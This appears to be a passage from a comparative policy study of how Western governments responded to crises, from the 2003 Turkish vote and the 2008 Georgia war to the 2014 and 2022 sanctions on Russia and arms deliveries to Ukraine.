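The United States also asked for much more than in the first Gulf War, when it had used Turkish bases and airspace but had not asked to bring in an army. Even then, with Iraq occupying Kuwait, parliament had barred foreign troops unless someone attacked Turkey, so a shock next door might not have been enough in 2003 either. Turks also put less value on any new promise because they believed that nobody had compensated them for their losses from the first war and the embargo, which they estimated at between $30 billion and $100 billion.

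On 20 March, with the war under way, Turkey's parliament approved American overflights by 332 votes to 202, according to RFE/RL (2003). The US Congress then approved $1 billion in aid, which Turkey could use to borrow $8.5 billion. Both the aid and the American request were much smaller than before. The earlier offer of payment failed when the request was unpopular, legally doubtful and easy to postpone, and the amount offered probably mattered less than any of these.

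### Georgia, August 2008

Georgia, a former Soviet republic, fought Russia over the breakaway region of South Ossetia. The war started on the night of 7 August 2008 and lasted five days. French president Nicolas Sarkozy brokered a ceasefire on 12 August, when France held the EU's rotating presidency.

The EU's leaders held their emergency summit on 1 September, almost three weeks after the fighting in Georgia had stopped. They postponed talks with Russia on a new partnership agreement, then decided in November to resume them. The EU also sent unarmed monitors to Georgia. NATO suspended meetings of its council with Russia and agreed the following March to restart them. Neither organisation imposed economic sanctions.

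Governments also disagreed about who was at fault. An EU-commissioned inquiry led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini concluded in 2009 that Georgia had begun the open war by shelling Tskhinvali, the region's main town, after a long period of provocations. It also found that Russia's advance deep into Georgia went far beyond reasonable defence. Governments that wanted to avoid a quarrel with Moscow could find some support in both findings.

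The short war can't fully explain the weak response, because Iraq overran Kuwait in about a day and a coalition still formed. Iraq then stayed, annexed the country and kept an army near the Saudi border, so other governments had both a conquest to reverse and a further attack to fear. Russia pulled back from most of Georgia that autumn, although it kept troops in South Ossetia and in Abkhazia, another breakaway region. Unlike Iraq, Russia also had nuclear weapons and a Security Council veto. Many governments might have hesitated even if Russia had plainly fired first and the war had lasted months.

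### From Crimea to economic sanctions

On 27 February 2014, days after protests toppled Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, armed men in uniforms without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. Russia at first denied that they were its soldiers. It organised a referendum on 16 March and annexed the peninsula two days later. The operation took 19 days, and very few people died.

The following table shows the time elapsed since the seizure of the parliament building. Most of the dates come from *EU restrictive measures in response to the crisis in Ukraine*, published by the EU Delegation to the Russian Federation.

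| Day | Date in 2014 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 March | EU foreign ministers condemn Russia's actions |
| 7 | 6 March | EU leaders order work on asset freezes and travel bans |
| 18 | 17 March | The EU applies these to 21 officials |
| 21 | 20 March | Leaders add 12 names and ask for plans for broader economic sanctions |
| 116 | 23 June | The EU bans imports from Crimea |
| 139 | 16 July | Leaders agree on further measures, including limits on economic cooperation |
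| 140 | 17 July | A missile brings down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine |
| 145 | 22 July | Ministers ask officials to finish preparing sanctions on four sectors |
| 152 | 29 July | The 28 member states agree on economic sanctions |
| 154 | 31 July | The EU formally adopts them |
| 197 | 12 September | A tougher version takes effect |

The March measures were quick but cost Europe almost nothing, because they affected only a few dozen people. The July package was the first to hurt the Russian economy. It restricted major state-owned banks' access to European capital markets, banned arms trade with Russia, and stopped exports of some technology for military use and oil production. The EU took 154 days to adopt these measures, which were much narrower than the general trade embargo the Security Council had imposed on Iraq by day 4 in 1990.

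### Whether the airliner explains the timing

All 298 people on board Flight MH17 died, most of them Dutch. Twelve days later, after months of hesitation, the EU agreed on economic sanctions. The Moscow Times' *EU Agrees to Economic Sanctions on Russia Over Ukraine* (2014) reported that the mood had "changed radically" because of the crash. The effect was probably strongest in the Netherlands, which also had the EU's largest trade deficit with Russia, according to The Soufan Center's *MH17 and EU-Russian Relations* (2014). The deaths gave the Dutch government a reason to act that outweighed its strong economic reason for caution.

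But the EU had been moving towards economic sanctions before the crash. Officials had been working on them since March, to have them ready if Russia destabilised Ukraine further. On 27 June, EU leaders set out what Russia and the separatists in eastern Ukraine had to do. On 16 July, the day before the crash, they concluded that neither had done it. The United States imposed its first economic sanctions the same day. On this account, evidence had been accumulating for months, and the crash only brought forward a decision the EU would have made anyway.

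The leaders' decisions on 16 July weaken that account. They had evidence of Russia's role and four months of preparatory work, but still chose milder steps, such as asking the European Investment Bank to stop financing new projects in Russia. Even after the crash, RUSI's *The Ball Back in Putin’s Court*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, described the EU's first response as vague and agreement on effective energy sanctions as almost impossible.

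Energy dependence may explain why EU governments waited until July, and it very likely explains why the package left gas out. Sanctions required all 28 governments to agree, so any one of them could block measures against a supply it relied on. But energy dependence can't explain why the EU changed course in July, because Europe needed Russian gas as much then as in March.

Silva and Selden (2019), in *Economic interdependence and economic sanctions*, tested whether the countries with the closest economic ties to Russia were the most opposed to sanctions. They scored speeches from European Parliament debates on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, and found a slight correlation in the other direction. The Baltic states, for example, had more trade to lose than most members but strongly favoured sanctions. That fits Walt's theory well, since these countries are small, border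 Russia and were once part of the Soviet Union.

The result is evidence against the simplest economic explanation, but it is less useful for explaining the delay. National governments decide on sanctions, not members of the European Parliament, and a government may press for exemptions in private whatever its country's members say in a debate. Total trade also doesn't measure a country's dependence on one pipeline.

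The September sanctions provide a rough check on the crash's effect, because no new crash prompted them. On 30 August, after Russian troops had entered the fighting in eastern Ukraine, EU leaders asked for new measures, which took effect 13 days later. The EU evidently needed about two weeks once leaders wanted to act and officials had drafts to work from. The crash therefore probably determined when the leaders decided to act, and the work done since March let them finish in 12 days. Without the crash, they might have imposed similar sanctions in September, when the presence of Russian soldiers was harder to deny, or they might have kept adding names to the list.

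The seizure of Crimea itself had hurried them much less. Russia had denied sending the troops and had taken control before anyone could have helped, so there was no advancing army to stop and little bloodshed to provoke the public. Some governments did revise their view of Russia, but no majority for joining NATO formed in Finland or Sweden after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008 or its seizure of Crimea in 2014. The quiet seizure of a province seems to alarm governments enough that they prepare, but not enough that they make large sacrifices to respond.

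### What 2014 left behind

The EU kept its new sanctions laws. Regulation 833/2014, which sets out the economic sanctions, has applied since 1 August 2014, and EU Monitor notes that the EU has amended it and the related acts many times. The EU's foreign policy chief proposes such measures, working groups of national officials and then the member states' ambassadors examine them, and ministers approve them unanimously. A regulation then makes the economic parts binding on every person and company in the EU. An amendment still needs every government's consent, but the EU can reuse the existing legal definitions and enforcement arrangements.

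The member states also got a lot of practice at agreeing on sanctions, because the economic sanctions expired unless all the governments renewed them, usually every six months. By December 2020 the sanctions had never lapsed. In March 2015 the governments had tied them to the Minsk agreements, the ceasefire terms for eastern Ukraine. Russia did not fulfil those terms, so a government that wanted to lift the sanctions had to explain why it was dropping the condition. By early 2021 the EU had also frozen the assets of 177 people and 48 organisations over threats to Ukraine's territory.

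The other legacy was a secret partnership that American and Ukrainian intelligence services formed after the annexation. Jones (2026) describes it in *Out of the Shadows*, a study for the US Army War College. The Americans were wary at first because Russian agents had thoroughly penetrated Ukraine's security service. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had already turned down one approach when Valeriy Kondratyuk, the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, travelled to Washington and gave the CIA a collection of top-secret Russian military documents. Cooperation grew after CIA analysts checked the material.

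The CIA spent millions of dollars training Ukrainian officers, whom it kept in separate teams to limit the risk of Russian infiltration. It supplied secure communications and built 12 secret bases near the Russian border to intercept Russian messages. The CIA and FBI helped set up a new directorate in Ukraine's domestic security service, separate from the rest, with recruits born after the country left the Soviet Union. Ukraine's military intelligence service later agreed to pool intelligence on Russia with the CIA and the British and Dutch services.

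President Barack Obama's administration let the CIA help Ukraine collect and share intelligence, but not carry out sabotage or killings inside Russia, because it feared provoking Moscow. In 2016 Ukraine ignored these limits and sent American-trained commandos to plant explosives at a Russian base in Crimea, but the mission failed badly. Joe Biden, then vice president, warned Ukraine's president that he would lose American support if it happened again. Some of Obama's advisers wanted to end the partnership altogether, but the CIA talked the president out of it.

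Jones's account of these years draws heavily on press interviews with officials from both countries, who had good reason to present the partnership as a success, so some of the detail may be flattering. But it is well established that the partnership existed before the full-scale war. When American officials first began to worry about a larger invasion, in the spring of 2021, the two countries had been sharing intelligence on Russia for years, and the Americans had learned to trust a Ukrainian intelligence service.

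## Sanctions on Russia, planned from November 2021 and imposed in February 2022

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The same day, EU leaders approved controls on technology exports to Russia and new restrictions on its banks. By day 4, Western governments had also cut Russia's central bank off from about half of its foreign reserves. In 2014 the EU had taken 154 days to adopt much weaker sanctions.

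How quickly the sanctions came together depends largely on the starting date used. American and European officials had been negotiating most of the package since November 2021, so it took them about three months. But the allies took up the freeze on Russia's reserves only after the invasion had begun. Because the freeze and the rest of the package involved the same governments and the same war, comparing them gives some idea of what the invasion added to the planning.

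### Warnings that many allies doubted

By mid-October 2021 American intelligence agencies had concluded from intercepted messages, satellite images and human sources that Russia was preparing to attack Ukraine on several fronts that winter. President Joe Biden shared this assessment with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy at a summit in Rome at the end of the month. According to Jones, only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible.

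In mid-November Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed the ambassadors of NATO's 30 members. Britain, Canada and the Baltic states accepted her assessment. French and German officials replied that Russia would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had in place. Others thought the build-up was an exercise or a bluff, and some feared that a strong reaction from NATO would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

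These doubts were reasonable. American intelligence on Iraq had been badly wrong in 2003, Washington was withholding its raw evidence to protect its sources, and Ukraine's own president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was sceptical. The French and Germans were right that Russia would struggle to occupy Ukraine with those forces, but they wrongly inferred that Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, would see this too.

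After a month of further briefings, the allies agreed to disagree about the intelligence but to start planning in case it was right. Planning requires little beyond officials' time, so even a government that thought an invasion unlikely could agree to it.

The White House also began to publish intelligence about Russia's plans. On 3 December it gave the Washington Post a declassified document and satellite photographs pointing to an attack by as many as 175,000 troops early in 2022. In January American officials said Russia had sent operatives to stage a fake attack on its own side, and they named Ukrainians they said were working for Moscow. In February they described a Russian plan to film a fake massacre, with actors playing the mourners.

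The disclosures did not deter Putin, but Stars and Stripes reported on the day of the invasion that they had helped Washington speed up sanctions talks that would normally have taken months. Khalid, in *Months before the Russian invasion, the White House started on a plan*, quoted Lee Feinstein, a former US ambassador to Poland, who also thought that sharing the intelligence had hurried the allies' decisions. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* was more doubtful about the strategy, partly because repeated warnings can come to seem like false alarms. Allied governments were also receiving private briefings, so it is hard to say how much the publicity added. Its main effect was probably to settle who was to blame. After the war in Georgia in 2008, European governments could disagree about who had started it, but in 2022 the Americans had described Russia's likely excuses before Russia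 could use them.

### The winter negotiations

In late November 2021, senior American officials met in the White House to discuss the Russian build-up. Janet Yellen, the Treasury secretary, said she would ask her counterparts abroad to prepare an economic response, according to The Wall Street Journal (*Unprecedented coordination from late November set the stage for aggressive sanctions*). From then until the invasion, top American officials spent 10 to 15 hours a week on secure calls with the EU and its member states, a State Department official told the Financial Times (*The New Era of Financial Warfare*, 2022).

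Two officials did much of the coordinating. Daleep Singh was Biden's deputy national security adviser for international economics, and Björn Seibert was chief of staff to Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Von der Leyen's office took the unusual step of running the European side itself because the EU had recently embarrassed itself over sanctions on Belarus. Member states had asked for so many exemptions for their own industries that those sanctions ended up much weaker than planned.

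Seibert met national representatives in groups of four or five, partly to prevent leaks. In these "confessionals", as he called them, he learned which exports each country could give up and where its government would face legal or political trouble. EU sanctions need unanimity, so it helped to hear objections in private while the list could still be changed.

Western leaders were meanwhile threatening sanctions in public. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, warned Russia on 25 November of "a high price", and Biden and Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, made stronger threats in December. The leaders didn't want to impose sanctions early. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, argued that sanctions stop deterring once a government imposes them. Singh later said that acting first would have split the allies.

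The Kremlin had reasons to doubt the threats, as RUSI's *Walking the Talk* observed a year later. The 2014 sanctions had been weak, and Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orban, called sanctions "doomed to failure" after meeting Putin in early February. Three days before the invasion, an EU spokesman said the EU had taken no decisions about new sanctions. This was legally true, although officials had largely finished their work on them.

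### Export controls, agreed in advance

The most complicated part of the package restricted sales of technology to Russia, including semiconductors, computers, telecommunications equipment, lasers, sensors and aircraft parts. The aim was to weaken Russia's armed forces and industry over several years by denying them components they couldn't easily replace.

An ordinary export control covers goods that leave the country imposing it. The United States also used its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American equipment, software or designs. A foreign factory that makes chips on American machines can therefore need US permission to sell them to Russia. The United States had already used the rule to severely weaken the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei.

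Even with this rule, Washington needed the Europeans. If one EU member left a product off its list, Russian companies could import it from stricter countries through that member. The negotiators agreed that American officials would police American companies, while the EU and its members policed European ones. Specialists needed three days just to match the American product codes with European ones.

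The controls would cost Europe far more than the United States. In 2021 the EU had exported about $100 billion of goods to Russia, while the United States had directly exported less than $10 billion. Boak (2022) reported in *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine* that the proposed bans would cost European companies several billion dollars a year, and that some governments were reluctant. Officials from both sides met in Brussels, Paris, London and Berlin in February, often for six hours at a time. When they got stuck, the Americans put Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, on the phone. She told her counterparts that once the body bags were coming out of Ukraine, "you're not going to want to be a holdout".

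Everyone agreed before the invasion. Raimondo credited the threat of an imminent attack, and her account is plausible even though she was describing her own success. She had asked governments to imagine how a refusal would look after an attack. This suggests that an expected shock can have some of the effect of a real one, at least when it seems close.

However, the Europeans had agreed to impose sanctions only if Russia invaded. If it didn't, they would give up no trade, and if the threat of sanctions kept the peace, they would have gained a great deal at no cost. Such a promise is much easier to make than a decision to stop selling immediately. The expected invasion was enough to get them to settle the details, but not to make them give up trade in advance.

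### The reserve freeze, agreed in a weekend

A central bank keeps foreign reserves to support its currency in a crisis and help pay for imports. Russia had built up about $630 billion. Exante Data's *Historical Freeze of Russia's Central Bank Reserves* estimated that about $130 billion of this was gold stored in Russia and about $500 billion was financial assets, mostly bonds and bank deposits.

To spend a foreign bond or deposit, the central bank has to instruct the institution that holds it to sell or transfer it. The freeze prohibited institutions in the participating countries from carrying out those instructions. Russia still owned the assets but could no longer use them.

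The freeze depended on several governments acting together and without warning. In June 2021 Russia held 16.4 percent of its reserves in dollars and 32.3 percent in euros, so if the Americans had acted alone, Russia could have kept using its euros. If the allies had debated the idea for weeks, Russia could have moved the money somewhere safer.

On the evening of 24 February, after EU leaders approved the measures officials had prepared, Zelensky spoke to them by video link from Kyiv and said they might not see him alive again. In a speech at the Brookings Institution in May 2024, Singh said that even as Russian tanks entered Ukraine, it had been "no sure thing" that the partners would impose severe sanctions together. In *Hollow Myths and Harsh Realities*, he credited Zelensky's address with giving them the emotional push they needed.

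Mario Draghi, the Italian prime minister and a former head of the European Central Bank, argued at that summit for freezing the reserves, because Russia could otherwise use them to soften the other sanctions. European officials soon learned that Russia's central bank had been asking commercial custodians about moving its assets. On Saturday 26 February, von der Leyen asked Draghi to settle the details directly with Yellen, who was still studying them. The allies announced the freeze that night, and by 3:30 on Monday morning in Brussels they had agreed the legal text. British officials worked through the weekend so that the rules would be ready before London's markets opened at 7 a.m. Switzerland and Japan said they would join. The rouble lost 20 percent of its value that Monday.

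| | Export controls | Reserve freeze |
|---|---|---|
| What the measure blocks | Sales of chips, aircraft parts and other technology to Russia | Russia's use of money and bonds that it holds abroad |
| When the allies began to negotiate | December 2021 | After the invasion began |
| When they agreed | Before the invasion | 26 February 2022, day 2 |
| Formal step | EU leaders approve them on 24 February, day 0 | Officials settle the legal text on 28 February, day 4 |
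| Main cost to the allies | Lost exports, mostly European | Other countries may trust the dollar and euro less |

Participants disagree about where the idea for the freeze came from. Two senior American officials told Boak that Washington had it in mind all along and kept it from the allies until the invasion, in case Russia moved its money. In the Financial Times' account, the freeze had not been a priority before the war. Chrystia Freeland, Canada's finance minister, sent Washington a written proposal a few hours after the invasion began, and Draghi then championed it in Europe.

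The American version is hard to reconcile with Yellen's hesitation on the Saturday. If the plan had been ready, she would presumably have already resolved her worries about its effect on the dollar. But the White House may have told only a handful of people about the idea, and all the officials quoted had an interest in claiming credit for their own side for a popular decision. In both accounts, the allies had not bargained over the freeze before the war and accepted it within about three days.

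### How much of the speed came from the invasion

The reserve freeze is the best evidence in this case that a shock can produce agreement without months of bargaining. The governments had seen compelling images of the war and heard directly from a victim, and they faced a fixed deadline because banks would start processing Russia's orders on Monday morning. A State Department official told the Financial Times that the horror of the invasion "really unlocked our ability to take further steps".

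But the freeze was also much simpler than the export controls. Governments had to instruct a limited number of financial institutions about one customer, without agreeing on thousands of products, and no European manufacturer lost sales directly because of it. Stuart Levey, a former US Treasury official, traced the method to the financial sanctions Washington had developed against Iran. The people involved had also been talking to one another all winter, and Draghi and Yellen had known each other for years as central bankers. A similar invasion with no warning might still have led to a freeze, but probably not by Monday.

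A better test is the proposal to cut Russian banks off from Swift, the Belgian-based messaging network that banks use to arrange international payments, because the allies discussed it both before and after the invasion. They spent part of the winter considering which banks to cut off. Officials were reluctant, then agreed on the same weekend as the freeze. The proposal was much the same in January and late February, so the invasion very likely changed their minds.

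The change was limited. The Europeans kept some Russian banks on Swift to keep paying for oil and gas, as PYMNTS noted. OMFIF's *Reserves freeze sends shivers through Moscow* (2022), a comment from a research group on central banking, argued that Europe's refusal to accept a complete Swift ban led to the reserves freeze. On this reading, the allies froze the reserves partly because a full ban would have cost them too much, which makes the freeze slightly weaker evidence of their resolve.

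Germany's decision on Nord Stream 2, a newly built gas pipeline from Russia, is harder to classify. Berlin had resisted American pressure over the pipeline for years, but it stopped the approval process on 22 February, two days before the full invasion and one day after Russia recognised two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent. A State Department official thought the decision persuaded hesitant Europeans because it showed that Germany would make sacrifices too. So one of the most reluctant governments acted after a smaller step by Moscow that was mostly a matter of legal status, though by then it had heard three months of warnings about what would follow.

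The winter's work gave governments a list of measures that they could carry out, and the invasion seems to have made them willing to accept the losses those measures would cause them and to add others. Wally Adeyemo, Yellen's deputy, said of the day of the invasion that "we kind of understood what plays we were going to call". Governments would not have imposed the listed measures without the invasion, but if they had not planned them beforehand, the EU might have spent the spring of 2022 arguing over product codes.

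### Who joined and who stayed out

Singh, who had left government by then, told a US Senate committee on 28 February 2023 that nearly forty countries, together representing more than half of the world economy, had joined the United States in its sanctions and export controls (Singh 2023, *Statement by Daleep Singh*). Besides the EU and the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, they included Australia, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Switzerland, which set aside its long tradition of neutrality.

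The total makes the coalition look broader than it was diplomatically. The EU accounts for 27 of these countries, and its members adopt sanctions together, so only about a dozen other governments decided separately. Nearly all the countries in the coalition were also rich, and many were already American allies.

China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Saudi Arabia did not join the sanctions. Neither did Turkey, a NATO member that sold drones to Ukraine while continuing to trade with Russia. Russia could veto a binding UN embargo like the one on Iraq in 1990, so each government had to decide for itself whether to join, and most did not.

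People in Delhi and Brasília had seen the same invasion on television as people in Berlin, so a visible shock was not enough to make their governments join the sanctions. Balance-of-threat theory explains part of this, because Russia was far away from them and didn't threaten them. Singh also reported objections that the sanctions wouldn't change Putin's mind and that they were an illegitimate use of economic force. He conceded to the senators that the United States had not yet won this argument in much of the developing world. Countries that might face an American freeze themselves had an obvious reason to dislike the precedent.

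### Oil and gas

Energy was Russia's largest source of export income, and sanctions on it would hurt Europe most. Boak cited an estimate that EU countries had paid Russia more than €13.3 billion for oil, gas and coal in the first three weeks of the war. EU governments froze Russia's reserves in a weekend but took months to act on oil and years to act on gas.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 March 2022 | The United States bans imports of Russian oil, gas and coal |
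| 43 | 8 April 2022 | The EU bans Russian coal, with a delay until August |
| 99 | 3 June 2022 | The EU adopts a ban on oil that arrives by sea |
| 284 | 5 December 2022 | The ban on crude oil and a price cap of $60 a barrel take effect |
| 346 | 5 February 2023 | A similar ban and caps on refined products take effect |
| 1,432 | 26 January 2026 | The EU adopts a law to end imports of Russian gas by late 2027 |

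The energy sanctions came in order of their cost to the governments imposing them, starting with the lowest. The United States bought little Russian energy and acted first. Coal was the easiest fuel for Europe to replace, and the EU banned Russian coal soon after killings of civilians were discovered in Bucha, near Kyiv. The EU's oil ban exempted pipeline oil because Hungary and other landlocked members depended on it. The EU had no general ban on Russian gas for nearly four years, although Russia cut off much of the supply in 2022.

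Oil also posed a technical problem, because a ban can increase the seller's income. Suppose sanctions cut the volume of Russia's oil exports by 20 percent and the resulting shortage raises the price by 40 percent. Russia then sells 80 percent as much oil at 140 percent of the old price, so its oil export income rises by 12 percent, while every importing country pays more.

The price cap was meant to avoid this by keeping the oil flowing while reducing what Russia earned from it. Tankers need insurance and finance, and companies in the G7 and EU provided about 90 percent of these services. Under the cap, they may provide them for Russian oil going to buyers in other countries only if the oil sells at or below the set price. India could therefore keep buying without joining the coalition, and use the cap to bargain for a discount. To sell above the cap, Russia would need its own tankers and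 insurers.

The U.S. Treasury (2023) called the price cap a major success. It cited Russian figures showing that the federal government's oil revenue in January and February 2023 was more than 40 percent lower than a year earlier, while supply held steady. The cap was not the only possible cause, since world oil prices had also fallen and the EU's import ban began on the same day as the cap. Singh was more careful in 2024, saying that sanctions were partly responsible for a drop of nearly 30 percent in Russia's oil tax revenue from 2022 to 2023. He also called the cap a compromise that was complex to enforce. Russia built up a "shadow fleet" of tankers to get around it.

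Energy is the main reason to doubt that shock alone explains how quickly governments imposed sanctions in February 2022. The shock of the invasion was the same for an oil ban as for the reserve freeze, but governments disagreed over oil because a ban would cost some of them more than others. Hungary, for example, had no seaport through which to import oil from elsewhere. Negotiators had also left an energy embargo out of the winter's plans, so officials had no agreed text to work from. But they had none for the reserve freeze either, which suggests that cost mattered more than the lack of preparation.

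### Evasion, the frozen money and the transatlantic split

The export controls took effect almost at once, but Russia found ways around them. By 2024 the coalition's exports to Russia had fallen by almost three-quarters, and by almost 95 percent for the items most important to weapons production. But Singh also said that 90 percent of the semiconductors and other microelectronics Russia imported in 2023 had come through China. Russia's imports of key components from all suppliers had fallen by only a third.

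Evasion was expensive for Russia. By Singh's figures, countries that sold it restricted goods may have been charging over 60 percent extra, and nearly 40 percent of the less advanced chips from China were defective. Singh helped to design the controls, so he had reason to present them favourably, but he admitted that Russia's arms industry might emerge stronger than before the war. The United States had put sanctions or controls on more than 4,500 people and organisations, many of them front companies set up after the invasion, but the budget of the office that enforces the export controls had hardly grown. The coalition had made a binding commitment within days, but two years later it was still working on an effective blockade.

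The reserves stayed frozen, and in June 2024 the G7 agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and repay the loans from the income the reserves earned. Freezing the reserves had taken a weekend, but agreeing to use the reserves themselves was much harder. About €210 billion of them is in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, and Belgium feared that it would be liable if Russia sued. In December 2025 EU leaders dropped a plan to lend Ukraine money against the reserves and decided to borrow €90 billion jointly instead.

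Cooperation between the United States and Europe weakened after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That September the EU and Britain lowered the price cap on Russian crude oil to $47.60 a barrel without the United States, and in February 2026 the EU lowered it to $44.10. The United States still imposed sanctions of its own in October 2025, on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. But a draft American peace plan that leaked the next month would have put $100 billion of the frozen reserves into American-led reconstruction projects, with half of the profits going to the United States.

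The EU also had to stop individual members from blocking the sanctions. Until December 2025 the freeze on Russia's reserves had to be renewed unanimously every six months, like the sanctions of 2014, so a single government could have released the money. The EU then used emergency economic powers, which require only a qualified majority, to keep the reserves frozen indefinitely. It also passed the gas law of January 2026 by qualified majority, treating it as trade and energy policy. Hungary and Slovakia voted against both measures.

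## Arms for Ukraine since April 2022

At first, Western governments armed Ukraine separately. On 26 February 2022, the day the allies announced the freeze on Russia's reserves, Germany dropped its refusal to send weapons and promised 1,000 anti-tank weapons and 500 Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. By late April, more than 30 countries had promised over $5 billion in military aid. The United States had promised about $3.7 billion of this, according to Travis Tailwind (2022), an American air base's newspaper.

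### The Ramstein meeting

On 26 April 2022, day 61 of the war, US defense secretary Lloyd Austin brought together more than 40 countries at Ramstein Air Base in Germany. His staff had organised the meeting in less than a week, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Austin*. The Ukrainian defence ministry's history of the meetings, *30th Ramstein* (2025), gives the date as 22 April, perhaps because the US Air Force published its notice of the meeting that day.

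The countries agreed to meet every month as the Ukraine Defense Contact Group. At a typical meeting, Ukraine's defence minister describes the situation at the front and lists what the army needs, and other ministers announce what they will give. Some donors at the first meeting asked to stay anonymous. American officers also used that meeting to publicise a coordination centre they had set up in Stuttgart to match requests with offers. Many donors didn't yet know about the centre.

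The group can't force members to give anything, so it probably relies mainly on their embarrassment at having nothing to announce. Officials from NATO's eastern members told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the meeting was needed to encourage hesitant countries, and Germany used it to promise 50 Gepard anti-aircraft vehicles.

An advantage of the Contact Group's lack of authority was that a reluctant member could stay silent while the others went ahead. A NATO programme would have needed consensus, which Hungary, having refused to send arms, could have blocked. States outside NATO could also join the group, and by September 2024 it had about 50 members.

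### From request to delivery

Ministers' announcements do not reliably show when weapons arrived. For example, the Ukrainian ministry writes in its history that Ukraine "received" American HIMARS rocket launchers at the meeting of 15 June 2022, about a week before the first launchers reached the country.

Some weapons did arrive quickly. In two announcements in mid-April 2022, the United States promised 90 howitzers, and nearly all of them were in Ukraine by the second week of May. The American military had them in stock, Ukrainian gunners needed only about a week of training, and few people in Washington thought that towed artillery would provoke Russia into widening the war.

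Other weapons took much longer. In this table, the request is President Volodymyr Zelensky's first prominent public appeal for each type of weapon. He asked the US Congress for air defence on 16 March 2022, and eight days later he asked NATO's leaders for one percent of their tanks and aircraft.

| Weapon | Request | Decision | First arrival | Days from request to decision | Days from decision to arrival |
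|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gepard anti-aircraft vehicles | 16 March 2022 | 26 April 2022 | 25 July 2022 | 41 | 90 |
| Leopard 2 tanks | 24 March 2022 | 25 January 2023 | 24 February 2023 | 307 | 30 |
| Abrams tanks | 24 March 2022 | 25 January 2023 | 25 September 2023 | 307 | 243 |
| F-16 aircraft | 24 March 2022 | 19 May 2023 | 4 August 2024 | 421 | 443 |

The F-16 dates are the least certain. On 19 May 2023 President Joe Biden agreed only to pilot training, and the United States approved the transfer of aircraft that August. The arrival date is the day Zelensky first showed the jets in public.

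Practical problems delayed the Gepards. The German army had retired them about a decade earlier, so the manufacturer had to refurbish them and crews had to learn to use them. Ammunition was also scarce, and much of it had been made in Switzerland, which was not a donor but could veto its transfer. Switzerland cited its neutrality and refused to let Germany pass the ammunition on.

Politics caused most of the delay in sending tanks. Many European armies owned German-made Leopards but needed Germany's permission to give them away. Olaf Scholz, the German chancellor, feared escalation and did not want Germany to act alone. Ministers in the Contact Group met on 20 January 2023 but did not reach an agreement. Five days later, Scholz promised 14 Leopards and let other owners send theirs. Biden promised 31 Abrams tanks the same day, although the Pentagon had argued that they were too difficult for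 Ukraine to fuel and maintain. Poland delivered the first Leopards within a month, so stocks and training can explain little of the ten-month wait for a decision.

The Abrams took longer to arrive because Washington had to prepare the tanks and train their crews. It first planned to send a newer model, then switched to refurbished older tanks to save time. The Contact Group did not agree to start the training until April.

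The political and practical delays in supplying F-16s were about equally long. Denmark and the Netherlands were willing to give Ukraine their jets but needed American permission, which Washington withheld for fear of provoking Russia. Once Biden agreed, Ukrainian pilots had to learn to fly a Western jet, often after improving their English, and Ukraine had to train mechanics and prepare airfields.

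Even then, the aircraft arrived slowly. Ukraine had received 49 F-16s by the summer of 2026, out of at least 79 promised, according to Solovian's *Evolution of Defense Support for Ukraine Within NATO and “Capability Coalitions”* (2026), a study for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. An American think tank had estimated in 2024 that Ukraine needed 216. Belgium had promised 30 in May 2024, but it was waiting for its own new F-35s and was due to hand over ten by the end of 2026, according to LB.ua's *Літаки від Бельгії та Франції ракети ППО й боротьба з реактивними БпЛА* (2026).

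CEPA, a Washington think tank, blames the delays largely on fear of escalation and argues that they may have prevented Ukrainian breakthroughs in the main offensives. Fear of escalation fits the delays in sending tanks and jets well, but the effect on the offensives is harder to establish, since nobody knows what would have happened if the weapons had arrived earlier. The absence of a wider war does not prove that the caution was pointless, because governments were cautious throughout.

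Zelensky asked for tanks and jets in the fourth week of the invasion, when the shock was at its strongest, and the allies turned him down. They agreed to send tanks ten months later, after Berlin and Washington had bargained over who would share the risk. So the shock seems to have persuaded governments to send weapons they already considered safe to provide, but it did much less to change their view of which weapons were safe.

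### How much governments gave

Money also began to take longer to approve. The US Congress passed its first aid law for Ukraine on 15 March 2022, day 19 of the war, and three more by the end of the year. The White House requested a fifth in August 2023, but Congress didn't pass it until April 2024, partly because some members demanded stricter controls on the Mexican border in return. The EU took about as long to create a fund for military aid to Ukraine, from July 2023 to March 2024.

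The Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, runs the most widely used database of aid to Ukraine. It distinguishes commitments, which are promises of money or weapons, from allocations, which are aid that a government has delivered or set aside for a specific delivery. *Ukraine Support Tracker* (Bomprezzi, Kharitinov and Trebesch, 2024), the note that introduced this distinction, reported that American military allocations averaged €2.9 billion a month from January to July 2023 and €0.57 billion a month for the rest of the year, while Congress held up the new law. American military aid had therefore already fallen sharply once before the retreat of 2025, under a president who wanted to send more.

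The distinction also changed the ranking of donors. Earlier releases had counted commitments and put the United States ahead of Europe from the start. When Bomprezzi and colleagues counted allocations instead, they found that Europe had led in total aid all along, though the United States was still slightly ahead in military aid in February 2024.

By that month the EU and its members had committed €146 billion and allocated 53 percent of it, or €78 billion. According to the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker*, by October 2024 Europe as a whole had allocated 52 percent of the €241 billion it had committed, and the United States had allocated 74 percent of its €119 billion.

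Much of the money Europe had committed was for programmes lasting several years, so the gap doesn't mean that Europe broke half its promises. Norway, for example, had committed €6.6 billion for 2023 to 2027 and had allocated €1.2 billion of it by February 2024. The EU had allocated none of its new €50 billion facility, which it had approved only that month. Most American commitments, by contrast, came from laws whose funds officials were expected to use up fairly soon.

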